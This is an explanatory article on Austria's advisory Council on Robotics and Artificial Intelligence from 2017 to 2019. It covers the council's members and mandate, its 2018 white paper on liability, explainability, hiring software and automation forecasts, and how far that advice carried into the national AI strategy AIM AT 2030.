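# The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI), 2017–2019

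## Why did Austria set up a council on robotics and AI, and who sat on it?

The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI, in German Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz) was a panel of outside experts that advised Austria's Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology (BMVIT) from 2017 to 2019. It had nine members, most of them professors, and Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien chaired it. Its job was to assess how robots and AI would affect the country's economy, law and society, and to advise the minister on how to respond. Austrian newspapers called it the "Roboterrat" (robot council). It published one white paper, in November 2018, which the government named as a basis for its national AI strategy.

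### The founding

The ministry presented the council in August 2017 at the European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in a Tyrolean village that draws Austrian politicians, scientists and business people. On 24 August the minister, the Social Democrat Jörg Leichtfried, sat on a panel there with Köszegi and Martina Mara, a psychologist who studies how people react to robots and who also joined the council. In their announcement of the panel, *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!*, the organisers asked who decides where robots will replace people, whether the economy would suffer if Austria resisted, and whether the country might even profit.

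The council's name does not seem to have included artificial intelligence at this point. On the day of the panel, ACIN, the automation institute at TU Wien, reported that its head, Andreas Kugi, had become a member of the "Rat für Robotik" (council for robotics). The longer name was in use by the time of the white paper.

Neither the ministry's information sheet on the new council nor the forum's programme quotes Leichtfried on why he wanted one, so his reasons have to be inferred. The limited evidence suggests a concern about jobs. In November 2016 the ministry invited Martin Ford, an American writer known for a bestseller on automation and mass unemployment, to give a keynote lecture, and Leichtfried opened the event (BMVIT, 2016). The ministry wrote in the invitation that it was studying technological trends to find political answers to them, and it asked specialists in labour sociology,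 job placement and personnel management to debate Ford's theses. Leichtfried had also spent four years in the 1990s as a legal officer at the Styrian branch of the Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents Austrian employees. This evidence is consistent with the questions on the Alpbach panel, but it doesn't prove his motive.

A year later, the council described its purpose more broadly. In the white paper *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (2018), roughly "shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and AI", its members wrote that the ministry had created the council to help develop and carry out a national strategy for both technologies.

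Leichtfried's ministry presented the council about seven weeks before a parliamentary election in which his party lost first place. The members first met on 24 October 2017, nine days after the election. In December the conservative People's Party and the right-wing Freedom Party formed a government, and Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party took over the ministry. The council therefore did nearly all of its work under ministers who had not set it up.

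Hofer kept the council and defended it in parliament. On 22 November 2018, he told the lower house of the Österreichisches Parlament that the council mattered because of the ethical and social questions AI raised, starting with which jobs would remain. Two weeks later, before the upper house, the Bundesrat (2018), he asked what driving schools would do once nobody held a steering wheel, and what attachment patients might form to a robot that lifts them out of bed every day. On security, he worried about what would fail if the 5G network went down and how far Austria should let foreign technology companies into sensitive projects. These were his reasons for keeping a council he had inherited, not necessarily the reasons it was set up, but they show that it had support beyond the party that founded it.

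### The survey

The ministry's (BMVIT) information sheet *Akzeptanz von Robotern* ("acceptance of robots") combined biographies of the first eight members with the results of an opinion survey. SORA, a social research institute in Vienna, had surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people aged 16 and over, half by telephone and half online. In the table, "agree" combines those who agreed strongly or fairly, and "disagree" combines those who agreed little or not at all.

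| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria needs a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| The law should settle in which jobs robots may replace people | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| People underestimate how much work robots do | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| We should reduce our dependence on machines and screens | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| Self-driving cars will be commonplace in a few years | 51% | 43% | 6% |
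| Robots will soon be as normal as smartphones | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Robots could do large parts of my own work (547 people in work) | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Robots will have feelings and human traits in 20 years | 16% | 75% | 9% |

People's feelings about robots depended heavily on the setting. Asked about robots in the household, 61% were enthusiastic or confident. Among people with jobs, only 36% felt that way about robots at work, and 54% were worried or angry. In health care, about two thirds would let a robot steady them while walking or take their blood pressure, but only 22% would let one give them an injection, and the same share would let one operate on them.

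The survey's two figures of 67% are decent evidence that few Austrians would have objected to a robot strategy, but much weaker evidence that they were asking for one. The ministry did not state on the sheet who had commissioned the survey, but it published the results under its own name, next to the biographies of the people it had just appointed, so the numbers served as an argument for a policy already under way. The wording also encouraged agreement, because respondents only had to agree that Austria needs a strategy, with no mention of what one would cost or contain, and people tend to say yes to such statements. That tendency cannot fully explain the results, since the same respondents readily rejected the idea of robots with feelings. The survey also provides little evidence about views on artificial intelligence, because every item on the sheet concerned robots, self-driving cars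 or machines in general.

Two thirds of the sample wanted a law on jobs, although only about a quarter of those in work thought a robot could do much of their own job. The ministry did not explicitly include this demand in the council's mandate.

### The mandate and its limits

Under the mandate, which the members printed in the white paper, the council had to identify and discuss present and future opportunities, risks and challenges arising from robots, autonomous systems and AI. It had to do so on the technological, economic, social and legal level. From that analysis it was to derive guiding principles in four areas:

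- **Economy:** conditions that encourage innovation, so that Austria makes full use of the technologies and its industry stays competitive.
- **Law:** rules that keep the use of robots and AI safe for people and society and that comply with EU requirements.
- **Prevention of harm:** measures to recognise possible dangers and disadvantages in time, and to cushion or prevent them.
- **Public information:** activities that inform people about the technologies and respond responsibly to their fears.

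The council then had to turn these principles into regular recommendations to the minister, with proposals for carrying them out. Job losses could fall under the prevention of harm, but the legal task concerned safety and EU law and did not include deciding which work humans should keep doing.

The council had no decision-making power. It could not issue rules or award research money, and its mandate did not oblige the minister to answer or follow its recommendations. No ministry had to consult it before drafting a bill. Its recommendations were, however, open to everyone in politics, business, science and society, and the members saw unsolicited advice as part of their role.

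Under the mandate, the guiding principles were to form a strategic framework for the ministry's own activities, but robots and AI also affect schools, labour law, hospitals and courts, for which other ministers were responsible. The members acknowledged this in the white paper, writing that their recommendations were "necessarily" addressed to every part of the federal government concerned. However, the other ministers had not asked for the advice, and the council did not report to them. Its subject also overlapped with those of other bodies, among them the national bioethics commission, a council for autonomous driving and the advisory board of the government's digitalisation agency. The members said they sought cooperation with all three, though the mandate set out no procedure for it.

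### Legal basis, money and staff

The mandate cites no law or decree and sets no term of office or budget. A separate order may have settled these points, but the members did not mention one when they described the council's origins. It is also unclear how long members served. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who sat on the council from the start, lists his membership as 2017 to 2021 (Coeckelbergh, in *policy advising*), two years beyond the end of the council's work.

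From 2018, the office of a larger advisory body, the Council for Research and Technology Development (Rat für Forschung und Technologieentwicklung), served as the robotics council's secretariat. The larger body's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2018*, describes this work as continuous support with content, public relations and running meetings. The office had ten staff. One of them, Walter Schneider, had seven listed duties, and the robotics council came last, after items such as EU research policy and coordinating a national night of science. The robotics council probably had part of one person's time, with help from colleagues.

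The ministry paid for this indirectly by financing the research council. Hofer told the Bundesrat that the research council cost €1.8 million a year, all of it from his ministry, but he gave no figure for the robotics council.

The same ministry paid for the robotics council and the research council (Rat für Forschung und Technologieentwicklung). The research council had its own office, and its members served a fixed term, which its chairmen noted in the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019* would end in autumn 2020. Four federal ministers, including the ministers of finance and education, were advisory members. The robotics council had a borrowed office and no ministers among its members, so its membership gave it no direct access to the finance minister.

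### The nine members

By November 2018 the membership was as follows.

| Member | Field | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sabine Köszegi (chair) | Labour science and organisation | TU Wien |
| Matthias Scheutz (deputy chair) | Cognitive and computer science | Tufts University, Massachusetts |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Philosophy of media and technology | University of Vienna |
| Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki | Industrial engineering | University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien |
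| Franz Höller | Industrial technology | KEBA AG, Linz |
| Sylvia Kuba | Digitalisation and work | Chamber of Labour, Vienna |
| Andreas Kugi | Automation and control | TU Wien |
| Martina Mara | Robot psychology | Johannes Kepler University Linz |
| Erich Schweighofer | Legal informatics, international and European law | University of Vienna |

Seven of the nine members worked at universities. The members attributed the council's wide range of disciplines to the complexity of the questions. The chair, Köszegi, is a scholar of work and organisations who studies how technology affects both. The engineers also had ties to business. According to the biographies that BMVIT published, Kugi worked with more than 40 companies and was an inventor on 93 patents.

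The members' expertise leaned towards robotics. Scheutz ran a laboratory for human-robot interaction, Mara studied how to design robots that people would find enriching, and Engelhardt-Nowitzki had been running degree courses in mechatronics and robotics when she joined. The council counted machine learning among the disciplines it covered, but none of its nine members held a post with "machine learning" in the title. This is understandable because the body started out as a council for robotics, but it became more of a limitation as the government's interest shifted to AI.

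Two seats were filled on a different basis, with one going to a representative of the Chamber of Labour and the other to a representative of the Federation of Austrian Industries. Nearly all employees belong to the Chamber by law, while the Federation is a voluntary association of companies. Including both sides fit Austria's long tradition of "social partnership", in which governments involve organised labour and organised business in economic and social policy, often before a proposal reaches parliament. The members gave a more specific reason in the white paper: they expected deep changes to the economy and to working life.

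Kuba held the labour seat from the beginning. She led the Chamber's programme on digitalisation and studied how technical change alters working conditions. The industry seat was still open when BMVIT published the first eight biographies and noted that the Federation would send its own expert. Höller, the chief technology officer of the automation company KEBA, almost certainly filled it. The council did not label him as the Federation's representative, but he is the only person on the 2018 list who was not on the earlier one, and no other member came from a company.

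### The link to Brussels

Köszegi and Coeckelbergh also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 experts that the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise it on AI policy. They had already joined the Austrian council the year before. The expert group is best known for its 2019 ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI".

The overlap was still useful to a small country like Austria, because much of its AI law was going to come from the EU. The council saw it as part of its job to exchange information with the Commission's experts and to help the Austrian government take an active part in European policy. Two of its nine members were among those experts, so it could learn where the European discussion was heading before drafts were published.

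## What did the 2018 white paper recommend?

The minister, Norbert Hofer, presented the white paper on 22 November 2018. It runs to just under 60 pages, and the council described it as its first written statement. The council was advising on a national strategy that did not exist yet, so much of the paper concerns how the government should develop one.

They grouped their main recommendations under three headings, which they called cornerstones.

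| Cornerstone | Aim | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Governance | All Austrians benefit from the technologies | Develop the strategy in small steps, with regular reviews and constant monitoring of research; involve affected groups and ordinary citizens; keep close to the EU's work on AI |
| Smart Innovation | Austria uses the technologies' potential and opens up new markets | Invest public money; train specialists and retrain employees; pick early applications quickly; try out risky ones in sandboxes; feed the lessons into funding policy |
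| Smart Regulation | People stay safe and keep their rights, without needless obstacles to innovation | Review existing law and ethical rules and add to them where they fall short; develop tools for certification and auditing |

The council also asked politicians to respect five principles: European ethical values, safe technology, human responsibility, attention to social and ecological consequences, and broad participation by citizens. It then discussed four fields of action: research and the economy, work and training, society and law, and public information. These categories overlap a good deal. For example, citizen participation is a principle, a recommendation on governance and a large part of the chapter on public information.

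Much of the white paper's advice would apply to any EU country. The members adopted the aims of the European Commission's April 2018 communication on AI without reservation. Their economic advice was more specific to Austria. They thought its small research community should look for niches and build on existing strengths rather than measure itself against China, the United States, Japan or Germany. They also wanted a policy on opening publicly held data, such as health records, to researchers while protecting the citizens concerned.

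### "Autonomous cognitive systems"

The council was founded for robots, so its members had to decide how much of AI to cover. They chose the umbrella term "autonomous cognitive systems" for systems that process what they perceive, build a model of their surroundings, plan towards a goal, act on those plans and improve through machine learning. Their examples ranged from self-driving cars and powered exoskeletons to software agents with no body.

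The council's members preferred the term because intelligent software was giving robots new abilities, which made it hard to distinguish a robot from an AI system. The Commission's definition of AI covered both voice assistants and drones. The members also expected rapid technical change and wanted a general word that they could narrow case by case.

This is a sensible choice for lawmaking, since responsibility for a harmful decision shouldn't depend on whether the machine has a physical body. The term fits statistical scoring tools less well, because they need not plan or pursue goals, yet some of the council's most serious worries were about these tools. The members rarely used the term after defining it and went back to writing "robotics and AI".

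### Responsibility and liability

The council's firmest position was that machines cannot and should not bear moral responsibility. Its members discussed a self-driving car that might ignore a stop sign to avoid a collision or, in the extreme case, have to choose whose life to protect in an unavoidable crash. They considered the moral status of such machines unclear, but wanted people to keep the ethical responsibility regardless.

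The council did not want developers to treat human responsibility as permission to leave ethics out of machines, and recommended building algorithms for ethical behaviour directly into their architecture. The two demands are compatible because a safeguard limits what a machine does, whereas responsibility determines who must answer when the safeguard fails. Lifts have emergency brakes, for example, but people don't blame the lift for an accident. The council did not resolve the harder problem of whose ethics the algorithm should follow where people disagree, as they do about the unavoidable crash.

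The council based its discussion of liability on existing law, under which only a person's conduct could be unlawful, not an autonomous system's error. Anyone harmed by a robot therefore had to trace the harm to its keeper, owner, user or manufacturer. If they had all taken reasonable care and the robot still did something nobody foresaw, the claim could fail. The council considered heavier maintenance duties and greater use of strict liability and product liability, under which the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It wanted more specific rules and standards rather than new basic principles.

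The members expected a similar shift in criminal law, with manufacturers and keepers bearing more of the duty of care and users less. They suggested holding the organisation accountable when no individual would be criminally responsible.

This approach leaves little need for legal personality, the idea that a robot could hold rights and duties of its own, as a company does. The council did not consider the question urgent but wanted to keep pursuing it. Giving it low priority seems right, because a robot with legal personality but no assets could not compensate anyone, and its manufacturer might use it to avoid liability.

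### Explaining decisions

The council recommended that AI systems be transparent and that the people affected be able to understand the systems' decisions, as far as this was technically possible and helped to protect those people. The limit to what was technically possible weakened the recommendation considerably, especially for deep neural networks, which were responsible for some of the most striking recent successes in AI. These networks acquire their knowledge implicitly from large numbers of examples, so there may be no explicit rule behind a decision for an engineer to look up, as there is in a rule-based system.

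The council mentioned two techniques that experts were discussing. An "ethical black box" would store information about a system's algorithms and decision rules for later examination. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to reach the opposite decision, without requiring anyone to inspect its internal workings.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

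Personnel management is a good case for judging the recommendations. The council reported that a considerable number of companies already used AI for it. Accenture used HireVue, a program that analyses video recordings of applicants, and Johnson & Johnson used HiredScore to rate candidates. Some of these systems inferred personality traits from recorded interviews and biographical details, then used those traits to assess a person's suitability for the job.

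The council warned that software could reproduce the stereotypes in its data, and that people often could no longer trace how much weight the software gave each factor. For example, if an Austrian firm trains a hiring program on records of its past hires, and its managers favoured men, the program may learn to do the same. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data may not help, because a career break can reveal it.

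A rejected job applicant would want to know why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, but it allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. The council interpreted the applicant's right to an explanation as not covering the algorithm itself. A counterfactual explanation could help by telling her, for example, that two more years of experience might have got her an interview. But it would not reveal whether women in general need two more years than men.

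Finding such a pattern requires an audit that compares the results for many applicants. The council's call for certification and auditing tools therefore matters more here than its call for explanations. However, the council did not specify who should carry out the audit, how large a difference between groups would be acceptable, or whether a firm could keep using a program that failed.

Hiring would presumably also count as one of the sensitive uses that the council wanted to test in a sandbox first. The council's glossary defines a sandbox as an isolated area in which nothing affects the outside environment. For hiring software, that could mean running it on old or invented applications while people continue to make the real decisions. Researchers, officials and the firm could then look for discrimination before it kept anyone from getting a job. Such a trial would not show whether recruiters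 would later follow the program's rankings without thinking. The council also left open how long a trial should last and who would decide that a product was ready. If the program still discriminated after the trial, a person or company would be responsible.

The EU's 2024 AI Act later provided for sandboxes and required high-risk systems to be checked against its requirements through conformity assessments. Financial regulators were already using sandboxes before 2018, so the resemblance is not evidence that the council influenced the Act.

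### Forecasts about work

The council doubted the gloomy job forecasts of Martin Ford, the ministry's guest speaker in 2016. It grouped Ford with the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne and wrote that experts strongly disputed such predictions, though the media often quoted them.

Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of disappearing within one to two decades. According to AMS Forschungsnetzwerk, the research network of Austria's public employment service, "high risk" meant a probability of automation above 70%.

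The council objected that forecasts of this type did not distinguish between single tasks and whole occupations. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the day advising clients, so a model that gives both the same risk will probably count too many jobs as lost. According to the science news service idw, Frey and Osborne's method put about 42% of German jobs at risk, but the share fell to 12% when Bonin and colleagues allowed for different tasks within the same occupation.

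The council gave more weight to newer figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Automation, skills use and training*, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, built on Frey and Osborne's expert assessment but used a survey of adults' skills to estimate the risk for individual jobs. IZA World of Labor (2018), a labour economics publication, summarised the results for 32 countries. About 14% of jobs, held by over 66 million workers, had a probability of automation above 70%. A further 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, and the OECD described these jobs as likely to change significantly.

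Both studies set the threshold for high risk at 70%, so that does not explain the difference between 47% and 14%. The OECD's two groups add up to 46%, so nearly half of all jobs are affected in both studies. The studies differ largely on whether those jobs would disappear or change.

For Austria, the council relied on the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna (IHS, 2017), which estimated that 9% of jobs, or about 360,000, were at risk in the medium term. About two thirds of these belonged to unskilled labourers, craftspeople and service workers, and the share of automatable work fell as education rose. The council wrote that the institute predicted that 9% of jobs would be automated, which is stronger than the institute's own wording. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, gave three reasons why a job at risk may well survive: firms adopt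 new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and the technology creates new jobs.

These lower estimates led the council to put retraining ahead of measures against mass unemployment. It cited a 2018 World Economic Forum survey in which companies expected 54% of employees to need some retraining by 2022 and 10% to need more than a year of it. The members also wanted to attract more women to technical jobs and to discuss how to support people who could not find work.

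The council expected automation to put pressure on clerical jobs as well as manual ones, since banks and retailers had already automated much of what their clerks did. Following the economist David Autor, it thought that total employment might not fall, but that jobs might split into demanding analytical work and simple manual work that was not worth automating. It saw digital assistants as both an opportunity and a danger. A taxi driver with a navigation system no longer needs to know the city, which might keep such jobs open to people with few qualifications but also make the work more precarious.

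The Austrian and OECD forecasts were made in 2017 and 2018, and the OECD forecasts use survey data from 2012 or 2015. All of them were made before chatbots could write reports and computer code, so the finding that education protects workers is probably the least reliable one for 2026.

### General intelligence

The council acknowledged that AI systems could already beat people at narrow tasks. Its examples included AlphaZero, a Google program that in 2017 learned to play chess at world-champion level within hours. But people count as intelligent because they can understand and solve new kinds of problems, which the council wrote that AI could not yet do with the methods then known.

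The council also cautioned against rash predictions about AI that could stir up needless fear. It pointed to analyses of AI forecasts from 1950 to 2012, which had found that experts' predictions did not converge, hardly correlated with one another, and showed no sign of being better than those of lay people. Forecasters also tended strongly to predict that the decisive advances would come 15 to 25 years later, which usually turned out to be too optimistic.

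That lesson is one-sided, because if experts predict no better than lay people, nobody had good grounds for expecting slow progress either. Past forecasts were too optimistic, but the next ones could be too pessimistic. The members came close to this point when they wrote that the speed of innovation made long-term forecasts difficult.

The council described AI as a set of systems that each handle a narrow task. That was fair in 2018 but is out of date in 2026, when a single model can write, translate, program and work through problems that are new to it. People still disagree about whether this amounts to human-like general intelligence. But these models are deep neural networks, a method the council described, so its view of what known methods could achieve now looks too pessimistic.

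### Public fears and participation

Some of the risks in the white paper are psychological. The members noted that people attribute intentions to robots, trust them and sometimes lie for them, and that this can happen even with a simple robot vacuum cleaner. They worried that one-sided attachments would leave users open to emotional manipulation, and asked for more research.

The white paper also recommended that citizens help develop the strategy, and cited the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI as a model. But it gave two different purposes for their participation. One chapter called for public debate on open questions, such as how AI might affect democracy and how to divide paid and unpaid work between people and machines. Another expressed the hope that participation would inform people and increase their acceptance of the technologies. If the organisers of a debate have already made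 acceptance the goal, citizens have little room to reject anything.

The council members took no position on whether a law should specify which jobs robots may replace, although most respondents in the ministry's survey had wanted one. Their most concrete proposals for the public were an informative website and school and kindergarten visits to research laboratories.

### What was missing

The newspaper Die Presse called the council's statements general but important. The recommendations did lack detail. The members asked for "significant" public investment but named no sum. They wanted early applications "as quickly as possible" but set no deadline and left the industries to be defined later. They did not assign any recommendation to a particular office.

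The council answered this criticism in the last chapter. It called the paper provisional and argued that nobody could plan for the long term on complete information when the technology was changing so fast. It recommended that the government develop a strategy step by step, starting with quick successes and urgent protective measures, and revise the strategy as it learned.

This is a good reason not to write a detailed ten-year plan, but a weaker one for leaving out the first steps. A government that wants to learn as it goes needs to know who will review the results and when. The council asked for regular reviews but specified neither, although its mandate included proposing how to carry out its advice. Even a purely advisory body could have suggested a sum, a date or a responsible office. The transport ministry (BMVIT) and the ministry for digital and economic affairs (BMDW) supplied some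 of these details in a cabinet submission dated the day after the presentation, *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), which named lead ministries and set a timetable.

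## How much of the council's advice reached Austria's AI strategy?

Most of the council's main recommendations have a counterpart in the strategy, though usually a weaker one. The white paper's influence is harder to establish, because the EU was working on the same questions at the same time and the ministry that had set up the council also led the drafting of the strategy.

### The cabinet submission

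On 23 November 2018, Norbert Hofer and Margarete Schramböck, the minister for digital and economic affairs, asked the cabinet to commission a federal AI strategy with the working title Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030). BMVIT and BMDW said the strategy would be based on the council's white paper, several international studies and the European Commission's April 2018 communication on AI. They wanted the drafters to coordinate closely with the council and planned to begin with a short mission statement that built on its advice.

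The ministers did not explain what close coordination meant. They reserved no seat for the council in the working groups and gave it no right to see drafts.

The dates also suggest that the white paper did not prompt the decision. Hofer had presented it only the day before, and two ministries are unlikely to agree on seven working groups and a timetable overnight. They had probably seen the text earlier, but the coalition had already given AI a prominent place in its programme for 2017 to 2022, and the council existed to help with a strategy. At this stage the white paper most likely provided expert backing for a plan the ministries already had.

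They divided the work among four ministries:

| Lead ministry | Working groups |
|---|---|
| Transport, innovation and technology | Research and innovation; infrastructure for industrial leadership |
| Digital and economic affairs | AI in the public sector; AI in business; governance, security and law |
| Labour and social affairs | Society, ethics and the labour market |
| Education and science | Skills and training |

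This meant that the ministries for schools and labour law now had to work on the subject too, which the council could not have brought about itself. The groups were due to start in January 2019 and report in May, and the ministers promised a finished strategy for the third quarter of that year.

### The drafting

The fullest account of what happened next is Gewessler (2021), a minister's reply to a written question from members of parliament, who asked in February 2021 when the strategy would be ready. Gewessler, a Green, had taken over the transport ministry in January 2020, shortly before it became the climate ministry (BMK).

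Between November 2018 and June 2019, about 170 experts took part in 14 workshops, two for each of the seven topics. They came from universities, research institutes, industry, and employers' and employees' organisations. The ministry also commissioned a two-day international conference with 200 participants, and officials met the council several times. Gewessler did not say what the council asked for at these meetings or whether officials changed anything as a result.

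The mission statement is probably the undated bilingual brochure *AIM AT 2030*, which presents the same seven fields. If so, the ministries did not adopt all of the white paper's positions. The council had insisted that people must keep the ethical responsibility for what machines do, but *AIM AT 2030* treats responsibility for the actions of AI systems as an open question that only a broad public dialogue could answer.

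Gewessler attributed the interruption to the election of autumn 2019, but the election explains only part of the delay. Work resumed in February 2020, and the two lead ministries had a rough draft by August. In April 2021, a year and a half after the election, they were still negotiating the final text. The strategy appeared later that year.

The order of events mattered more for the council than the length of the delay. The council met with the ministry while the experts were collecting ideas. By the time the two ministries wrote their draft in 2020, the council had stopped work and could not object if they softened a recommendation.

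Officials in the transport ministry probably wrote at least the introduction to the strategy. Its first chapter opens with almost the same sentence as one in *AIM AT 2030* (Wiesmüller, 2019), a foreword to an issue of an engineering journal, which called AI the "blockbuster" of global technology debates. Wiesmüller worked in the ministry's department for key technologies. Officials there would have known the white paper well.

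### Where the strategy names the council

BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the published version of AIM AT 2030, mentions the council in two passages of its main text, apart from the list of sources.

One is the definition of AI. The strategy describes AI systems as analysing their surroundings and acting autonomously to reach certain goals, and adds that the council, for example, therefore called them "autonomous cognitive systems". It does not use the term again. The drafters seem to have inserted it as an illustration in a definition they already had, rather than taking the definition from the white paper. The sentences on either side of this mention of the council also appear in the brochure, almost word for word, but without the council's term. The brochure is almost certainly older, because its funding figures end in 2017 and the strategy's run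 to 2020. Both versions closely resemble the Commission's 2018 definition, which the council had itself quoted.

The other passage is in the section on ethics, which lists the international organisations then working on principles for AI and credits the council with laying the foundations for the discussion in Austria. The strategy takes its own principles from the High-Level Expert Group in Brussels: AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It does not mention the five principles in the white paper.

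Some of the council's ideas may have reached the strategy this way, since Köszegi and Coeckelbergh sat on the expert group. But the group had many other members, and its guidelines do not show which ideas came from these two.

The strategy does not cite the council on law, work, training or research, although these subjects fill most of the white paper. Citations are weak evidence of influence, because a ministry can cite its own advisers out of courtesy, but the change over time is still informative. In 2018 the ministers listed the white paper first among the foundations of the strategy, and three years later it was one of 31 sources.

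### Shared wording

Two of the eleven goals in the cabinet submission nearly repeat clauses of the council's mandate. One calls for legal conditions that make the use of AI safe for people and society and that meet EU requirements. The other calls for measures to recognise possible dangers in time and to cushion or prevent them. The main change is that the goals no longer mention robots. The strategy itself includes a shortened version of the second goal.

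The formula repeated in the strategy came from the mandate the ministry gave the council. The members printed that mandate at the front of the white paper, so anyone who compares only the white paper and the strategy could mistake the repetition for the council's influence. The repetition shows that officials kept using the same formula, and it would look the same if the council had written nothing.

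A phrase from the white paper's last chapter is better evidence. The council members advised against attempting an all-encompassing strategy, or "großer Wurf", a German idiom for one bold stroke that settles a matter. AIM AT 2030 says that it is not a final "großer Wurf" for the coming years and calls itself an "agile" strategy that will remain open to changes.

The idiom is common, so its use in both texts doesn't prove borrowing. But both put it in quotation marks and use it to reject the same kind of strategy, on the grounds that technology changes too fast for a fixed plan. Officials from the council's own ministry also helped write Austria's strategy, so borrowing is the most likely explanation.

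### Shared content

The table compares seven of the council's recommendations with the corresponding parts of the strategy.

| Subject | White paper (2018) | AIM AT 2030 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step revision | Develop the strategy in small steps, with fixed reviews | "Agile" strategy with regular updates; a working group of several ministries oversees them |
| Sandboxes | Set them up for sensitive, high-risk applications | Examine whether to allow them in strategic areas |
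| Certification and auditing | Develop suitable tools | Examine concepts for auditing; help shape EU rules on certification |
| Citizen participation | Involve citizens in developing the strategy | Public dialogue and citizens' forums while carrying it out |
| Retraining | Extensive measures for employees | Support for vocational and company training; self-tests of AI skills |
| Technology monitoring | Monitor research and technology continuously | Examine whether to found an observatory for AI's effects on work |
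| Funding | Significant, targeted public investment | Continue and expand funding, with no overall sum |

The drafters adopted the recommendation on revision most fully. The council had also recommended action on sandboxes, auditing and monitoring, but the drafters promised only to look into it. About a quarter of the 64 measures in the strategy's summary table similarly commit the government, wholly or partly, to examining or evaluating something.

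The purpose of the sandboxes also changed. The council had proposed a sealed-off test area, but BMK had in mind a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out a product under real conditions, within a limited area, period or group of users, even if the general law does not yet permit it. In the council's version, a firm could run hiring software on invented applications, whereas in the ministry's it might use the software on real applicants for six months. The drafters wanted an assessment of the consequences to accompany such trials, but applicants could still lose out on a job. The trials would, however, show how recruiters behave when they use the software for real decisions, which the council's isolated test would miss.

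Citizens were supposed to help develop the strategy, but the drafting relied mainly on experts. According to Wiesmüller, there were also online consultations. The drafters acknowledged that they had not been able to include every group and promised to involve more people later. By then the main goals were set, so citizens could more easily influence how the government carried out the strategy than what it aimed to achieve.

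The strategy did include funding figures, but mostly for money the state had already spent or committed. The state had put €910 million into AI research between 2012 and 2020. The brochure gives €349.9 million for 2012 to 2017. If the two figures are comparable, which is uncertain, annual spending roughly tripled after 2017. The increase came before the strategy was published, so the strategy cannot have caused it. The newer programmes were small, with €7 million for projects on AI and the environment and €4 million for companies that wanted to develop trustworthy AI.

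### The EU as an alternative explanation

Similarities between the council's recommendations and AIM AT 2030 do not show that the council influenced the strategy, because both drew on European AI policy. The council had adopted the Commission's 2018 goals for AI unchanged. AIM AT 2030 states that it closely follows the two pillars of the European approach, an "ecosystem of trust" and an "ecosystem of excellence". Gewessler added that the drafters had studied other countries' AI strategies when deciding how to organise Austria's.

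This explains much of the table. The Commission wanted Europe to prepare for economic change, invest in AI and create a suitable ethical and legal framework. An Austrian strategy written in 2021 would probably have covered retraining, funding and certification even without a council. The council's members had wanted certification tools developed at European level, so leaving much of that work to the EU partly matched their advice.

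Advice that was less typical of EU documents is a more useful test of the council's influence. The warning against a "großer Wurf" meets this test fairly well. The advice that Austria should look for niches in research appears in both the cabinet submission and the strategy, but it is weaker evidence because any small country might come to that conclusion. The drafters also wanted to raise Austria to the top level worldwide in AI innovation, which fits poorly with the council's advice not to measure the country against the large nations.

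The EU explanation accounts for what the strategy contained better than for why Austria began it in November 2018. The council may have helped get it started by giving the ministers a document they could present as expert groundwork, even if they had already made up their minds.

### What the drafters left out

The biggest omission concerned robots. They appear in the strategy as examples of AI and as a subject of research, but the main text does not cover the psychological risks the council had described, such as emotional attachment to machines and the manipulation it makes possible.

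On liability, the strategy went less far than the council. It promised to review whether existing product liability law was sufficient. The council had suggested greater use of strict liability, and holding organisations accountable under criminal law when no individual was responsible. Neither idea is among the measures in the strategy's main text. The main text also has no measure to support people who cannot find work, although the council had wanted the country to discuss such support.

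The strategy kept the council's concern about hiring software but changed the remedy. The council had warned that such programs could reproduce prejudices against certain groups. The strategy singles out gender bias, which it says could be especially high in automated decisions such as hiring, and responds with a measure to fund, coach and connect more women who develop AI. That may be worthwhile, but it would still take an audit to show whether a program had treated a rejected applicant fairly, and the government had promised only to examine concepts for audits.

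Elsewhere the strategy went further than the white paper. The government wanted to make basic digital education a compulsory school subject with at least four hours in the timetable. It promised to push for labels on AI systems and to require trustworthy AI in public procurement. The council had asked for a policy on opening publicly held data, and the strategy turned this into a plan for each ministry to write its own data strategy. Schramböck wrote in her preface that people must always make the administrative decisions that directly affect other people, which fits the council's view of responsibility.

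Changes of government also affected the strategy. The 2018 submission, under Hofer, included a goal to introduce AI in police work. The strategy, under Gewessler, contains a narrower promise to examine AI for cybersecurity and against cybercrime, and climate protection has become a major theme. The council had not asked for police use of AI and had mentioned climate-friendly uses only briefly, so the minister in charge explains the content on both subjects better than the council's advice does.

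### After publication

The strategy is usually said to contain 91 measures. The summary table in its main text lists 64, so the others are presumably in the annex on fields such as agriculture, health and construction. The table shows which of the strategy's three goals each measure serves, but it has no column for a deadline, a budget or a responsible ministry.

The white paper had the same gaps. Developing a strategy in steps can fill them, but only if the work continues. The drafters set up a working group under the two lead ministries to oversee implementation and updates, but set no date for the first update. When the members of parliament asked in 2021 how and when the government would evaluate the strategy, Gewessler said it depended on the talks between the ministries. Her own ministry was not preparing any bills based on the strategy.

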